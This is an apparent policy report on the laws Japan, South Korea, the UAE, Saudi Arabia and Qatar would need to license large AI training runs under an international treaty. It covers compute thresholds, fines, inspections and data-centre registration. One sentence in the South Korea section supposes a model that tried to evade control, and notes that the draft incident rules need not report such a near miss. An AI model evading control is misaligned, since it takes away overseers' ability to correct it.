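The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 is the most useful law Japan already has. It requires a licence to export listed goods or transfer listed technology abroad, including over a network. The government can add to the lists by cabinet order, and the law lets it control exports of goods to carry out a treaty. The heaviest penalties, for cases involving weapons of mass destruction, are a fine of one billion yen for a company and ten years in prison for an individual.

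Once officials had listed the technology, they could therefore stop a developer from sending a half-trained model to a foreign data centre. Open-weight models would be harder to control, because the licensing rules exempt technology that its owner makes public. The same Act lets the government screen foreign purchases of stakes in sensitive Japanese companies, which could prevent a buyer from acquiring a developer to take its models abroad. None of these powers applies to a Japanese company that trains a model in Japan and keeps it there.

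Under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, operators of essential services, such as electricity and banking, must submit their plans before they install certain important systems or hire a contractor to maintain them. Ministers can recommend changes and then order them. They might use this power to keep an unsafe model out of the power grid, but the model's developer could continue training it. The Act also lets the government keep sensitive inventions secret, but only if somebody has applied to patent them, and developers don't need to patent their models.

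Laws passed in May 2025 will let the police and the armed forces disable servers used in serious cyberattacks. They could use this power against an AI system that was attacking Japanese networks, but not against a training run.

### How Japan scores on the checklist

The right-hand column follows the outline of November 2026, which the government may change before the bill reaches the Diet.

| Power | Law in force | With the planned amendment |
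|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban and punish | None | Penalties for defying orders or failing to report, but not for development |
| 2. License | Only for exports and some foreign investment | No change |
| 3. Require declarations | Voluntary answers to surveys | Serious incidents and information on request; no routine declarations of training runs or chips |
| 4. Inspect | None for AI development | Unconfirmed for Japanese officials; no plan to admit foreign inspectors |
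| 5. Order a stop | None for training | Safety orders to service providers, after a recommendation |
| 6. Reach abroad | Export controls | Foreign services with enough users in Japan |
| 7. National authority | A coordinating headquarters and a testing institute without powers | A larger role for the institute; no agreed power to share secrets with a treaty body |

The amendment would meet most of a light treaty's requirements, but the bill would need three additions. The AI Safety Institute would need a right to test covered models before release, whether or not anyone in Japan used them yet. Companies would have to report near misses as well as serious harm. Officials would need permission to share what they learned with the treaty body, because Japan's National Public Service Act makes it a crime for them to disclose secrets learned at work.

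### A separate act for a licensing treaty

Japan could put licences for training runs into the AI Promotion Act, but a separate statute would be better. The Act is a basic law meant to encourage development, and basic laws normally leave binding rules to other statutes. The government could also submit a separate bill to the Diet together with the treaty, which needs the Diet's approval too. Japan's chemical weapons law is a separate act of this kind, and it combines permits, penalties and visits by international inspectors.

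Eight provisions would be enough:

1. *Threshold.* A cabinet order sets the amount of training compute above which a run needs a permit, and it must follow the treaty's figure. The act itself defines the offence and the maximum penalty, which a cabinet order cannot do on its own. Japan's export-control law already works in this way.

2. *Permit and penalty.* Training above the threshold without a permit is a crime from the first day, whether or not officials have issued a warning. Companies also pay a surcharge based on turnover. Japanese criminal law normally sets fines as fixed sums, but competition law already has surcharges that grow with sales.

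3. *Declarations.* Developers declare large runs before they begin, and owners of large clusters register their chips.

4. *Inspection.* Officials may enter data centres and developers' offices, together with inspectors from the treaty body. Refusing them is an offence. Japan's Supreme Court accepted this arrangement for tax inspections in 1972, without requiring a warrant, although officials who wanted to enter by force would still need one.

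5. *Stop orders.* The authority can halt a run at once. The Administrative Procedure Act normally gives a company a chance to respond before officials act against it, but makes an exception for urgent cases. A company that sues to cancel an order must obey it in the meantime unless a court suspends it.

6. *Reach.* The offence applies to Japanese nationals and companies abroad and to anyone in Japan who directs a run elsewhere. Foreign developers that do business in Japan must name a representative there who can receive orders. In 2022 the government pressed dozens of foreign technology companies to register under a similar rule in company law, and Google, Meta and Microsoft did so.

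7. *Authority.* One public body grants permits, receives declarations and deals with the treaty organisation, while the AI Safety Institute does the testing.

8. *Information.* The authority may share confidential information with the treaty body and other parties, which must protect it. This should answer some of the concern about trade secrets that companies raised in November.

The hardest choice is which body should be the authority. The AI Strategy Headquarters has the rank but consists of the whole cabinet, which can't examine permit applications. The economy ministry has more technical staff and oversees the agency that houses the institute, but it also promotes the AI industry. Japan has had a bad experience with letting one ministry both promote and regulate an industry. At the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the economy ministry promoted nuclear power and also contained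 the agency that regulated nuclear safety. The Diet moved safety regulation to an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority the following year.

An independent AI commission would avoid repeating this mistake but would take time to staff. A reasonable compromise would be to start with a unit in the Cabinet Office, under a minister who does not manage the subsidies for domestic models, and to set a date in the act for moving to a commission.

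MIRI's treaty would require more than these eight provisions. Its limits on research would conflict with Article 23 of the constitution, which guarantees academic freedom, and the AI Promotion Act directs the government to respect the independence of university researchers. The Diet could move faster on a licensing treaty. It passed the AI Promotion Act three months after receiving the bill, though that bill included no penalties for companies.

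## How far does South Korea's AI Basic Act already go?

South Korea already has the kind of statute that Japan is drafting. Since 22 January 2026, the AI Basic Act has required developers of the largest models to manage risks and report to the science ministry, which can order a company to comply. If South Korea joined a treaty, it would therefore already have a regulator, legal definitions and some authority over foreign companies. But the Act gives the ministry no power to approve or block a training run.

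Article 32 of the Act sets the rules for what officials call high-performance AI. Other parts cover AI-generated content and AI in sensitive fields such as hiring and medicine. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces the Article 32 rules partly to a Californian safety bill that the state's governor vetoed. Park teaches law at Seoul National University and sits on the presidential council that sets AI strategy.

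### Which models the Act covers

Article 32 applies once the total computation used to train an AI system reaches a threshold. The Act leaves that threshold to presidential decree, which the government can issue without a vote in the National Assembly.

Sources disagree about what the decree contains. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, describes the decree of 21 January as little more than commencement dates and transitional arrangements, with none of the safety rules that had appeared in the drafts. This is almost certainly a misreading, because the articles it lists are the supplementary provisions, which come after the main text of a Korean decree. Park cites the main text by article and paragraph, as does Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a briefing from a Korean law firm. Both place the safety threshold in Article 24 and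 the rules for foreign companies in Article 29. The ministry had also said in December that it would make no major changes to the draft, according to Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025).

Under Article 24 of the decree, the safety duties apply only if an AI system meets all three of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
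- its risks could have a broad and significant effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights

The first condition is a total number of operations, but *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) and Eichen's article for IAPP both describe it as operations per second. Performing that many operations each second would take about 250 billion chips of the kind used in this reference's examples.

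The second and third conditions would cause problems under a treaty. The government added them in the decree, which narrowed the duty in Article 32, where only computation is mentioned. To enforce the duty, officials may have to show that a model is state of the art and could cause widespread harm, and a developer could dispute both. A model might also stop being state of the art within a year without becoming any less dangerous. If a treaty set its threshold in compute alone, South Korea would regulate fewer models than it had promised to.

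### Has any model met the conditions?

In September 2025, when the decree was still a draft, The Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, though the government expected that some would. When the Act took effect in January 2026, the government still believed that no existing model met the criteria (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). As far as is publicly known, by the start of December the ministry had not named any model that did.

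Outside estimates are hard to reconcile with the government's view. Park cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Developers rarely publish these numbers, and Park calls the projections speculative. But even if the estimate for Grok 4 were four times too high, the model would still exceed the compute threshold. Officials may have thought that such models did not meet one of the other two conditions, or may have been waiting for developers to come forward.

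No Korean model has reached the threshold, according to Park, but Korean companies may soon have enough chips to train one that does. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 advanced chips to the government and four large companies, each of which would get at least 50,000. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 50,000 of them would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days.

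### What a covered developer has to do

A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must send the results to the ministry. Non-binding guidelines published in January add detail. As Eichen describes them, the developer should document its risk assessments, update them every quarter and assign the work to a group independent of its development, business and marketing teams. After acting to reduce a risk, it should repeat the assessment to see whether the measure worked.

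The ministry has been trying to make the details binding through a notice under Article 32. The notice was still a draft on 24 August, when the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry to postpone it. Under the draft, a developer would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning about it. After that initial report, the developer would have seven days to report on its first response and 15 days to submit a final report.

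BSA argues that these deadlines are too short, noting that California normally allows 15 days and requires a report within 24 hours only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A treaty body would want the earlier warning, since a problem with a model used in many countries could spread in far less than 15 days. The draft's bigger weakness is that it covers only incidents that have already caused harm. A developer that discovered its model had tried to evade control, and stopped it in time, might not have to report the attempt.

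The draft also sets out how to count compute. The total includes data preparation and fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a model, but a developer may leave out operations that did not substantially improve performance. BSA objects that the draft never defines "substantially". BSA has an interest in a narrower law, but its objection is right. A developer just over the threshold could claim that part of its training run did not substantially improve performance, and parties to a treaty might settle such claims differently.

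Another dispute concerns companies that modify somebody else's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 10²⁵. Under the draft, if the change is substantial and the model now meets the conditions, the second company takes on all the safety duties and the first has none, although the second did only a tenth of the training and may know little about the rest. BSA wants the second company to answer only for the risks its own changes create, but then nobody would answer for risks from the first nine-tenths of the training. A better rule would require the first company to give its training records and safety tests to anyone it allows to continue the training.

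All these duties come late for a treaty meant to control training. Under the guidelines, a developer has three months to file its safety documents after it determines that its system meets the conditions. A site with 100,000 chips could complete three more runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The company in the late-declaration example would not have to file at all, because its run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP was less than a third of the Korean threshold.

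The Act may not cover a developer that doesn't provide its model to others. It defines an AI developer as someone who develops *and provides* AI, so a company that used a powerful model only for its own research could argue that it doesn't qualify. The company could also argue that a partly trained model is not yet an "AI system", which the Act defines as a system that infers results, such as predictions or decisions, that affect real or virtual environments (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET English translation, 2025).

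### Foreign companies

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company with no address in South Korea must appoint a representative there if it meets any of these criteria:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
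- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year
- an earlier fine for disobeying an order under the Act

The leading American developers that lack a Korean office would probably meet at least one of the thresholds for appointing a local representative. The representative files the company's safety results, helps it comply with other parts of the Act, and gives the ministry a contact in the country. But the representative is unlikely to know much about a training run in the United States and has no power to stop it.

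A company that wants Korean customers may cooperate anyway. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded the Chinese developer DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app in the country while it dealt with concerns about personal data. The regulator had influence because DeepSeek wanted to offer its app there. The regulator would have had much less influence over a foreign company that rented Korean chips to train a model for customers elsewhere.

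The Act does little to constrain the owner of those chips. Article 25 is the only article on data centres in the list published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), and it belongs to the chapter on fostering the industry. It is meant to help companies build data centres and places no safety duties on their operators.

### Investigations, orders and fines

If the ministry suspects a breach of the safety duties or receives a complaint, it can demand documents and send officials to a company's premises. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. In December 2025 BSA asked that officials be required to get a court's permission for on-site inspections and that a complaint alone not be enough to justify one.

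An order to stop a breach does not necessarily require a developer to stop training. A developer that has assessed its risks, taken measures and submitted its results has complied with Article 32, even if the ministry finds the model frightening. If the developer has skipped the assessment, the ministry might argue that the developer should suspend the model until the assessment is done. That argument is plausible for a model already in use but weaker for one still in training.

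For now the ministry is mostly not enforcing the Act. Its grace period runs until at least January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it, according to Jie. Lawyers disagree about whether the grace period covers corrective orders. Shin & Kim say it does, while Eichen thinks the ministry can still issue them. The ministry announced the grace period as a policy, so its legal powers are unchanged. But the disagreement may not matter much in practice, because the ministry can hardly order a company to correct a breach it has chosen not to investigate.

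If a developer neglects its safety duties, the ministry must first issue an order, and can fine the company only if it ignores that order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The only crime in the Act is leaking official secrets, which applies to members of the national AI committee, not developers.

The computing for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $139 million, some 7,000 times the maximum fine, if chips rent for $2 an hour. This assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, so the run takes about 69 million chip-hours. The figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but it is in line with what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said about GPT-4, which was that it had cost more than $100 million to train. Epoch's estimate of the computing used to train Grok 4 would imply a cost of nearly $700 million at the same price.

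The maximum fine of $20,000 would pay for about six minutes of training on a site with 100,000 chips, and would not buy one of the H100 chips in MIRI's example. Even if the ministry could impose it every day of a 29-day run, the fines would total about $580,000, less than half a percent of the computing cost.

Lee wants higher penalties and compares the Korean maximum with the EU's €35 million. That figure applies to banned uses of AI, and the maximum for a large company can instead be 7% of its worldwide turnover. For providers of general-purpose models, the EU maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. South Korea already allows much larger fines for privacy violations than the AI Basic Act does. In August 2025, its privacy regulator fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won over a data leak, almost 4,500 times the Act's maximum.

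### The Act and the seven powers

| Power | What the Act provides | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban and punish | No offence for developers; small fines for ignoring orders | Amendment |
| 2. License | None | Amendment |
| 3. Require declarations | Safety results and incidents, but nothing before training and nothing on chips | Notice for faster reports; amendment for the rest |
| 4. Inspect | Ministry officials can investigate AI companies; no foreign inspectors | Amendment |
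| 5. Order a stop | Orders to end a breach of the Act, but not a lawful training run | Amendment |
| 6. Reach abroad | Foreign companies that affect the Korean market or users | Decree for more representatives; amendment for Koreans who train abroad |
| 7. National authority | A ministry with legal powers and a safety institute; no clear right to share secrets | Amendment |

South Korea is closest to meeting the requirements of a light treaty. The ministry can already require safety results and incident reports, a power that Britain and Japan lack. South Korea would still need to give its AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, the right to test a model before release. The Act gives the institute a legal basis, but Article 32 lets developers assess their own models and send in the results.

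### What the government could change by decree

The government could lower the threshold to the treaty's figure and delete the two extra conditions without going back to the National Assembly. Article 32 sets no minimum for the threshold. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁴ would probably cover Korean developers for the first time. They would have more reason to oppose this change than they had to oppose a threshold that only American companies were likely to reach.

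The decree also determines which foreign companies need a representative. The government could extend this requirement to any company that trains a large model on Korean chips, whatever its revenue. It could also narrow the exemption for AI used only for defence or national security, since the Act leaves the details to the decree. A ministry notice could shorten the three-month filing period. It could also define incidents to include near misses, though a company might challenge that definition as going beyond the Act.

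Changing a decree takes about two months. The ministry put the main decree out for comment on 12 November 2025, and the president signed it ten weeks later. The ministry published amendments on other subjects on 21 May 2026, to take effect on 21 July, as Shin & Kim reported. Changing a decree is much faster than changing a statute, but too slow for the emergency changes in MIRI's draft, which apply at once. Korean law allows shorter consultation in urgent cases, and the government could prepare for such cases by having the decree refer to whatever threshold the treaty currently sets.

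### The amendments a licensing treaty would need

A decree can only fill in what a statute has delegated to it, and the Act delegates nothing on licences, crimes or foreign inspectors. The National Assembly would have to make eight changes:

1. *Licence and offence.* Nobody may carry out a training run above the threshold without a licence. The rule has to cover anyone who trains a model, including a company that never provides it to others. Unlicensed training is a crime, and companies also pay a penalty based on turnover.

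2. *Declarations.* Developers declare a large run before it starts and again before they enlarge it.

3. *Data centres.* Operators register large clusters of chips, check that customers have a licence for runs above the threshold, and keep records of who used the chips.

4. *Inspection.* The ministry's power to enter premises extends to data centres and does not depend on suspicion. Inspectors from the treaty body may come too.

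5. *Stop orders.* The authority can halt a run at once, with an order to the developer, the data-centre operator or both.

6. *Testing.* The AI Safety Institute has a right to test covered models before release.

7. *Conduct abroad.* The licensing rule applies to Korean companies wherever they train. Individuals need less drafting, because the Criminal Act already covers crimes that Koreans commit abroad and extends that rule to offences in other statutes unless they provide otherwise.

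8. *Information.* Officials may share companies' secrets with the treaty body and other parties. At present an official who did so could be prosecuted for disclosing official secrets.

These changes could go into the existing Act, which already has a chapter of duties for companies. The drafters would have less to write than in Japan or Britain, because the ministry, the institute, the compute threshold and the system of representatives already exist. They would still have to decide whether the science ministry should issue the licences. The ministry promotes the AI industry and pays for Korean companies to develop large models, so it has the same conflict of interest as Japan's economy ministry. A separate licensing commission would be safer, and the ministry could handle applications until the commission had enough staff.

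The presidential council has told the ministry to revise the rules on whom the Act protects, how developers and the businesses that use their models share responsibility, and when companies must disclose that they use AI. A study group set up in March is also expected to look at Article 32, including whether compute is still the right measure, according to BSA, which takes part in the group. Park thinks the threshold needs rethinking because models now gain much of their ability from computation they do after training, while answering. The American think tank ITIF also wants the Assembly to amend the compute trigger (*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, 2025).

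Park's point is a good reason to add other tests. But dropping the compute test would make it harder for South Korea to join a treaty, because a licensing authority needs a measure it can apply before training starts.

The Assembly can move quickly when the parties agree. A committee merged nineteen AI bills into one on 26 November 2024, and the full Assembly passed it a month later. It amended the Act again in December 2025, before the main provisions had taken effect. But an earlier version had lapsed in 2024 after objections from activist groups and the national human rights commission, and the present Act passed as a law mainly for promoting AI. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy, told reporters in January that "the goal is not to stop AI development through regulation". A licensing amendment would make his ministry responsible for stopping development by any developer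 that failed to meet the conditions.

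## What law would the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar need?

South Korea's AI law regulates developers but places almost no obligations on the companies that own the chips. A law for the Gulf would have to regulate the chips first. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have some developers of their own, but much of the computing power they are building is for foreign companies whose engineers and managers will stay abroad. American technology companies are looking into moving some of their computing overseas, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE want to host it, according to *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, an analysis from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf.

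### What the three countries have built so far

The UAE had 476 megawatts of working data centres in 2026, the most in the Gulf, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). That figure covers all data centres, not only those for AI.

The UAE's main AI project is a campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 leads it with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Zanon (2026) reported in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full capacity could use power equivalent to a quarter of the country's current demand.

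The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI will use. Its first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But on 23 November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site as under construction. Epoch expects it to reach one gigawatt in early 2028.

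The war with Iran has changed the plans for the rest of the campus. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources expected the later phases to be spread around the country, with some buildings underground and the most sensitive perhaps inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. If the sources are right, a treaty body would find the sites harder to monitor from outside, because satellite images show little of a buried building. The government would also have good reason to keep any register of data centres secret.

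In Saudi Arabia the main builder is Humain, which belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In October it announced plans for 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The first chips were due in the last quarter of 2026.

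Humain's larger sites are further off, and its six-gigawatt campus is best read as an ambition. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that construction had begun on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, has a preliminary agreement to take up to half of that first phase, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. In October, a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, with an option to double it, was still out to tender (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026), and a contractor had only just won the infrastructure work for the six-gigawatt campus (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026). Humain is also looking for outside money and may struggle to find customers, according to Hancock (2026),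 in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*.

Qatar started later and has much less computing power. Its AI company, Qai, is a subsidiary of the country's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority. Qai and the Canadian investor Brookfield plan to put $20 billion into AI infrastructure in Qatar (La República, *Brookfield abrirá una oficina en Doha para ampliar su fuerte presencia*, 2026). The projects under way there are small by comparison. The developer Syntys began work on a 20-megawatt site in November (MEED, *Syntys breaks ground on 20MW Qatar data centre*, 2026), and the Qatari operator MEEZA has a contract to supply 3.6 megawatts for cloud and AI work (Technical Review Middle East, *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal*). The joint venture between Qai and Brookfield is also financing a data centre of more than one gigawatt at Drax power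 station in Yorkshire, England (MEED, *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project*, 2026). Qatar could therefore end up with a stake in more computing power there than it has at home.

### How fast could a 200-megawatt site train a frontier model?

If a 200-megawatt site held 100,000 current AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it would perform 10²⁰ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

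The calculation assumes that each chip accounts for two kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, and that one customer uses the whole site for one uninterrupted run. It also assumes the chips are Nvidia Blackwells, which can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and that the developer gets 40% of that in practice, or about 10¹⁵. The older H100 gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ on the same basis, the figure used in this reference's earlier examples.

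Published figures for Gulf projects allow a rough check. Epoch projects that Stargate UAE will have the computing power of about 2.02 million H100s when it reaches one gigawatt, which is 404,000 for every 200 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) equates Humain's 84 megawatts with about 27,000 chips, which is 64,000 for every 200 megawatts.

| Basis for the estimate | Chips per 200 megawatts | Useful operations per chip each second | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
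|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions above | 100,000 | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE | 404,000 H100-equivalents | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 7 days |
| Humain's plan | 64,000 | 10¹⁵ | 18 days |

Epoch's figure is probably too high for the first 200 megawatts, because it describes a site in 2028 with newer chips. It does match the estimate in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* that two gigawatts at a planned Stargate site in Texas would equal 4.2 million H100s. The Humain estimate is probably too slow, since some of Humain's chips will be a later model that does more than 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. One to three weeks is therefore a reasonable range. A developer using only a quarter of the site would need four times as long.

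If a regulator took a month to answer a licence application, the training run could finish before it replied. At the middle estimate, the site would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban in MIRI's draft treaty begins, in under three hours, and 10²⁵ FLOP in 28 hours. On Epoch's figures, the complete one-gigawatt site would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day and a half.

A strict treaty with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP could cover even Qatar's small projects. If MEEZA's 3.6 megawatts all went to AI training, they would power about 1,800 chips, enough to reach that threshold in less than a week. The same chips would need 21 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a treaty with that higher threshold would cover little in Qatar until Qai's larger sites opened.

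The UAE has already produced a model that MIRI's draft would have banned. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of text. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The institute used chips rented from Amazon, so a law that covered only Emirati data centres might not have applied to the training.

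### Which of the existing rules bind anyone?

The UAE has no federal law regulating the development or use of AI, according to *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, a briefing by the regional law firm Al Tamimi & Company. Its criminal, civil and data-protection laws apply to AI, but none of them limits which AI models a company may train.

On 14 June 2026 the UAE's prime minister announced a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which reports to the cabinet and takes over the work of three older bodies. The minister of state for AI, Omar Al Olama, chairs it. According to the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, the authority will propose legislation, set standards, lead the national AI strategy and work to increase the digital economy's contribution to GDP. It is also to ensure compliance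 "across federal entities", meaning government bodies, but the announcement mentions no power to license, inspect or punish a company. The law firm Al Tamimi & Company notes that the authority's practical importance will depend on whether it can make and enforce rules.

The UAE therefore has an obvious candidate for a national authority under a treaty. But experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention showed that naming an authority is easier than the rest of implementation, and this body was designed mainly to help the government use more AI.

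Saudi Arabia has a Responsible AI Policy and a National AI Risk Management Framework. Neither is a statute, and CMS notes that Saudi AI guidelines are not binding by themselves. Ministries and state companies may still follow the documents because their superiors tell them to. An American developer renting chips from Humain would have to follow them only if its contract required it.

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) has binding powers over personal data. The kingdom's communications regulator has some binding powers over data centres, because companies that sell data-centre services must register with it under rules from 2023. The rules cover service quality and reliability. The regulator could use them to learn who runs a site, but not which models its customers train.

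Qatar regulates AI by sector. Its national guidelines on ethics and security are voluntary, but the banks and insurers that the central bank supervises must follow its September 2024 AI guideline and get its approval before they introduce a high-risk AI system. Qatari officials therefore have some experience of deciding whether a company may use an AI system. The guideline does not apply to Qai, MEEZA or their customers, who are not financial firms.

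### Do fast decrees bring enforcement?

Gulf rulers can legislate quickly by decree, as the UAE did with its nuclear law. The numbering of the UAE's decree-laws suggests that it issued about two dozen in 2025. One replaced the main statute on contracts and civil liability, according to Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026).

Enforcement can take much longer. The UAE's data-protection decree was issued in September 2021 and took effect in January 2022. It gives a Data Office the power to audit companies, order them to comply and fine them. But by June 2026 the government had not issued the regulations needed to make the law workable, and the office had never become fully operational, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). No regulator was clearly responsible for supervising private companies. The office is now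 part of the new AI authority, which also takes over the unfinished regulations.

The UAE may be repeating the pattern with its 2025 child-safety decree, which gives companies until January 2027 to comply. The decree leaves the penalties to later regulations, according to Clyde & Co's *UAE issues landmark Child Digital Safety Law* (2026). An AI decree written this way would require a licence for training but set no penalty for training without one.

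Saudi Arabia issued a data-protection law in the same month as the UAE. The government postponed and amended it, but published the regulations in September 2023 and required companies to comply a year later. So laws made by decree are not always enforced slowly. Enforcement depends on someone in government wanting the law to work, and under an AI treaty the people with the power to enforce it would often own the companies concerned.

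In the UAE, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. He also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company with a stake in OpenAI, and the council that sets the emirate's AI policy. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and state investors, and that funds from the region were discussing joining its next financing round, which could raise $20 billion to $30 billion. A regulator that ordered OpenAI to stop a run at Stargate UAE would be acting against a customer of the ruling family's company and might also reduce the value of the state's own investment.

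Saudi Arabia is similar. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is prime minister and chairs both the Public Investment Fund and Humain. SDAIA, which would be the natural regulator, answers to the prime minister and built the Arabic language model that Humain now offers to the public. Qatar's only binding AI rule comes from its central bank, whose governor also chaired the Qatar Investment Authority in 2025.

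Fines would do little to deter state-owned AI companies. If Humain paid one, the money would move from a company the Saudi state owns to the Saudi treasury. The law would need other penalties, such as taking chips out of use or making managers personally liable.

There is some evidence that Emirati regulators can be strict. The UAE's nuclear regulator supervises a majority state-owned plant. The first reactor was supposed to start in 2017, but the operator needed more time to train its staff, and the regulator did not grant an operating licence until February 2020. According to Morgan Lewis, the data-protection commissioners in two of the UAE's financial free zones also investigate companies and impose sanctions.

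Strict regulation in both examples depended on outsiders. The nuclear plant needed foreign fuel, foreign engineers and the approval of international reviewers, who would have noticed if the regulator had yielded to pressure. The free zones attract foreign banks by promising impartial enforcement, so lax enforcement would drive customers away. The commissioners' record is also little evidence of how they would treat a company owned by the president's brother. An AI regulator would have less outside pressure to be strict, because the foreign developers that rent the chips generally want their runs to continue.

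State ownership could make enforcement easier when the ruler wants a training run stopped. A phone call to G42 or Humain might get the chips turned off within the hour, sooner than a British authority could issue an order. Other governments would reasonably worry that the ruler might instead want the run to continue. They would have no court to turn to, and a national regulator would be unlikely to tell them about the run. A Gulf decree therefore needs foreign inspectors and direct reporting to the treaty body more than a British or Japanese statute does.

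### Three countries, seven powers

| Power | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban and punish | None | None | None |
| 2. License | None for training | None for training | Only for high-risk AI in financial firms |
| 3. Require declarations | None for chips or training runs | Registration of commercial data centres, but not of chips or runs | Only from financial firms |
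| 4. Inspect | Personal data only, with little enforcement outside the free zones | Personal data and data-centre services | Personal data and financial firms |
| 5. Order a stop | No AI-specific power; influence as owner of G42's sites | No AI-specific power; control of Humain as owner | No AI-specific power; control of Qai as owner |
| 6. Reach abroad | Export controls on weapons-related goods and technology | None for AI training | None for AI training |
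| 7. National authority | New AI authority, with no announced powers over companies | SDAIA, with powers over personal data | None named |

Saudi Arabia is slightly ahead on declarations because it already registers data centres. The UAE has the most to regulate and, outside its free zones, the weakest record of enforcing digital rules against private companies. Qatar has time to legislate before its larger sites are built. None of the three could stop an unlicensed training run today except through state ownership or contract terms.

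### A decree for data centres

A licensing treaty would require roughly the same decree in each country, and eight articles would be enough. The decree would deal mainly with data centres, since their operators are in the country even when their customers are not.

1. *Registration.* Anyone who owns or operates chips above the treaty's capacity limit registers them before switching them on, and reports later additions and moves. The register lists the location, the number and type of chips, and the main customers. Electricity companies may not connect a large site until it has registered. That would catch anything the size of Stargate, though not a cluster of a few dozen chips. The authority keeps the locations secret, as a list of them would be valuable to anyone planning an attack.

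2. *Licences for large runs.* A developer needs a licence before it starts a training run above the threshold. An operator may not supply the computing power until it has seen the licence. Runs split between several sites count together, which matters in the UAE if the campus becomes a network of smaller data centres. The Emirati decree has to be federal, since a law made by Abu Dhabi would not cover a site in the mountains of Fujairah.

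3. *Records.* Operators record which customer used how many chips and for how long, and keep the records for five years. An inspector could then check a developer's story by multiplication. A customer that had 50,000 of the chips in the example above for 20 days could have done about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so a claim to have trained a model with a tenth of that would need explaining. The customer may have spent the rest on answering users' questions, but it would have to show this. To limit surveillance, the records would not include what users had typed.

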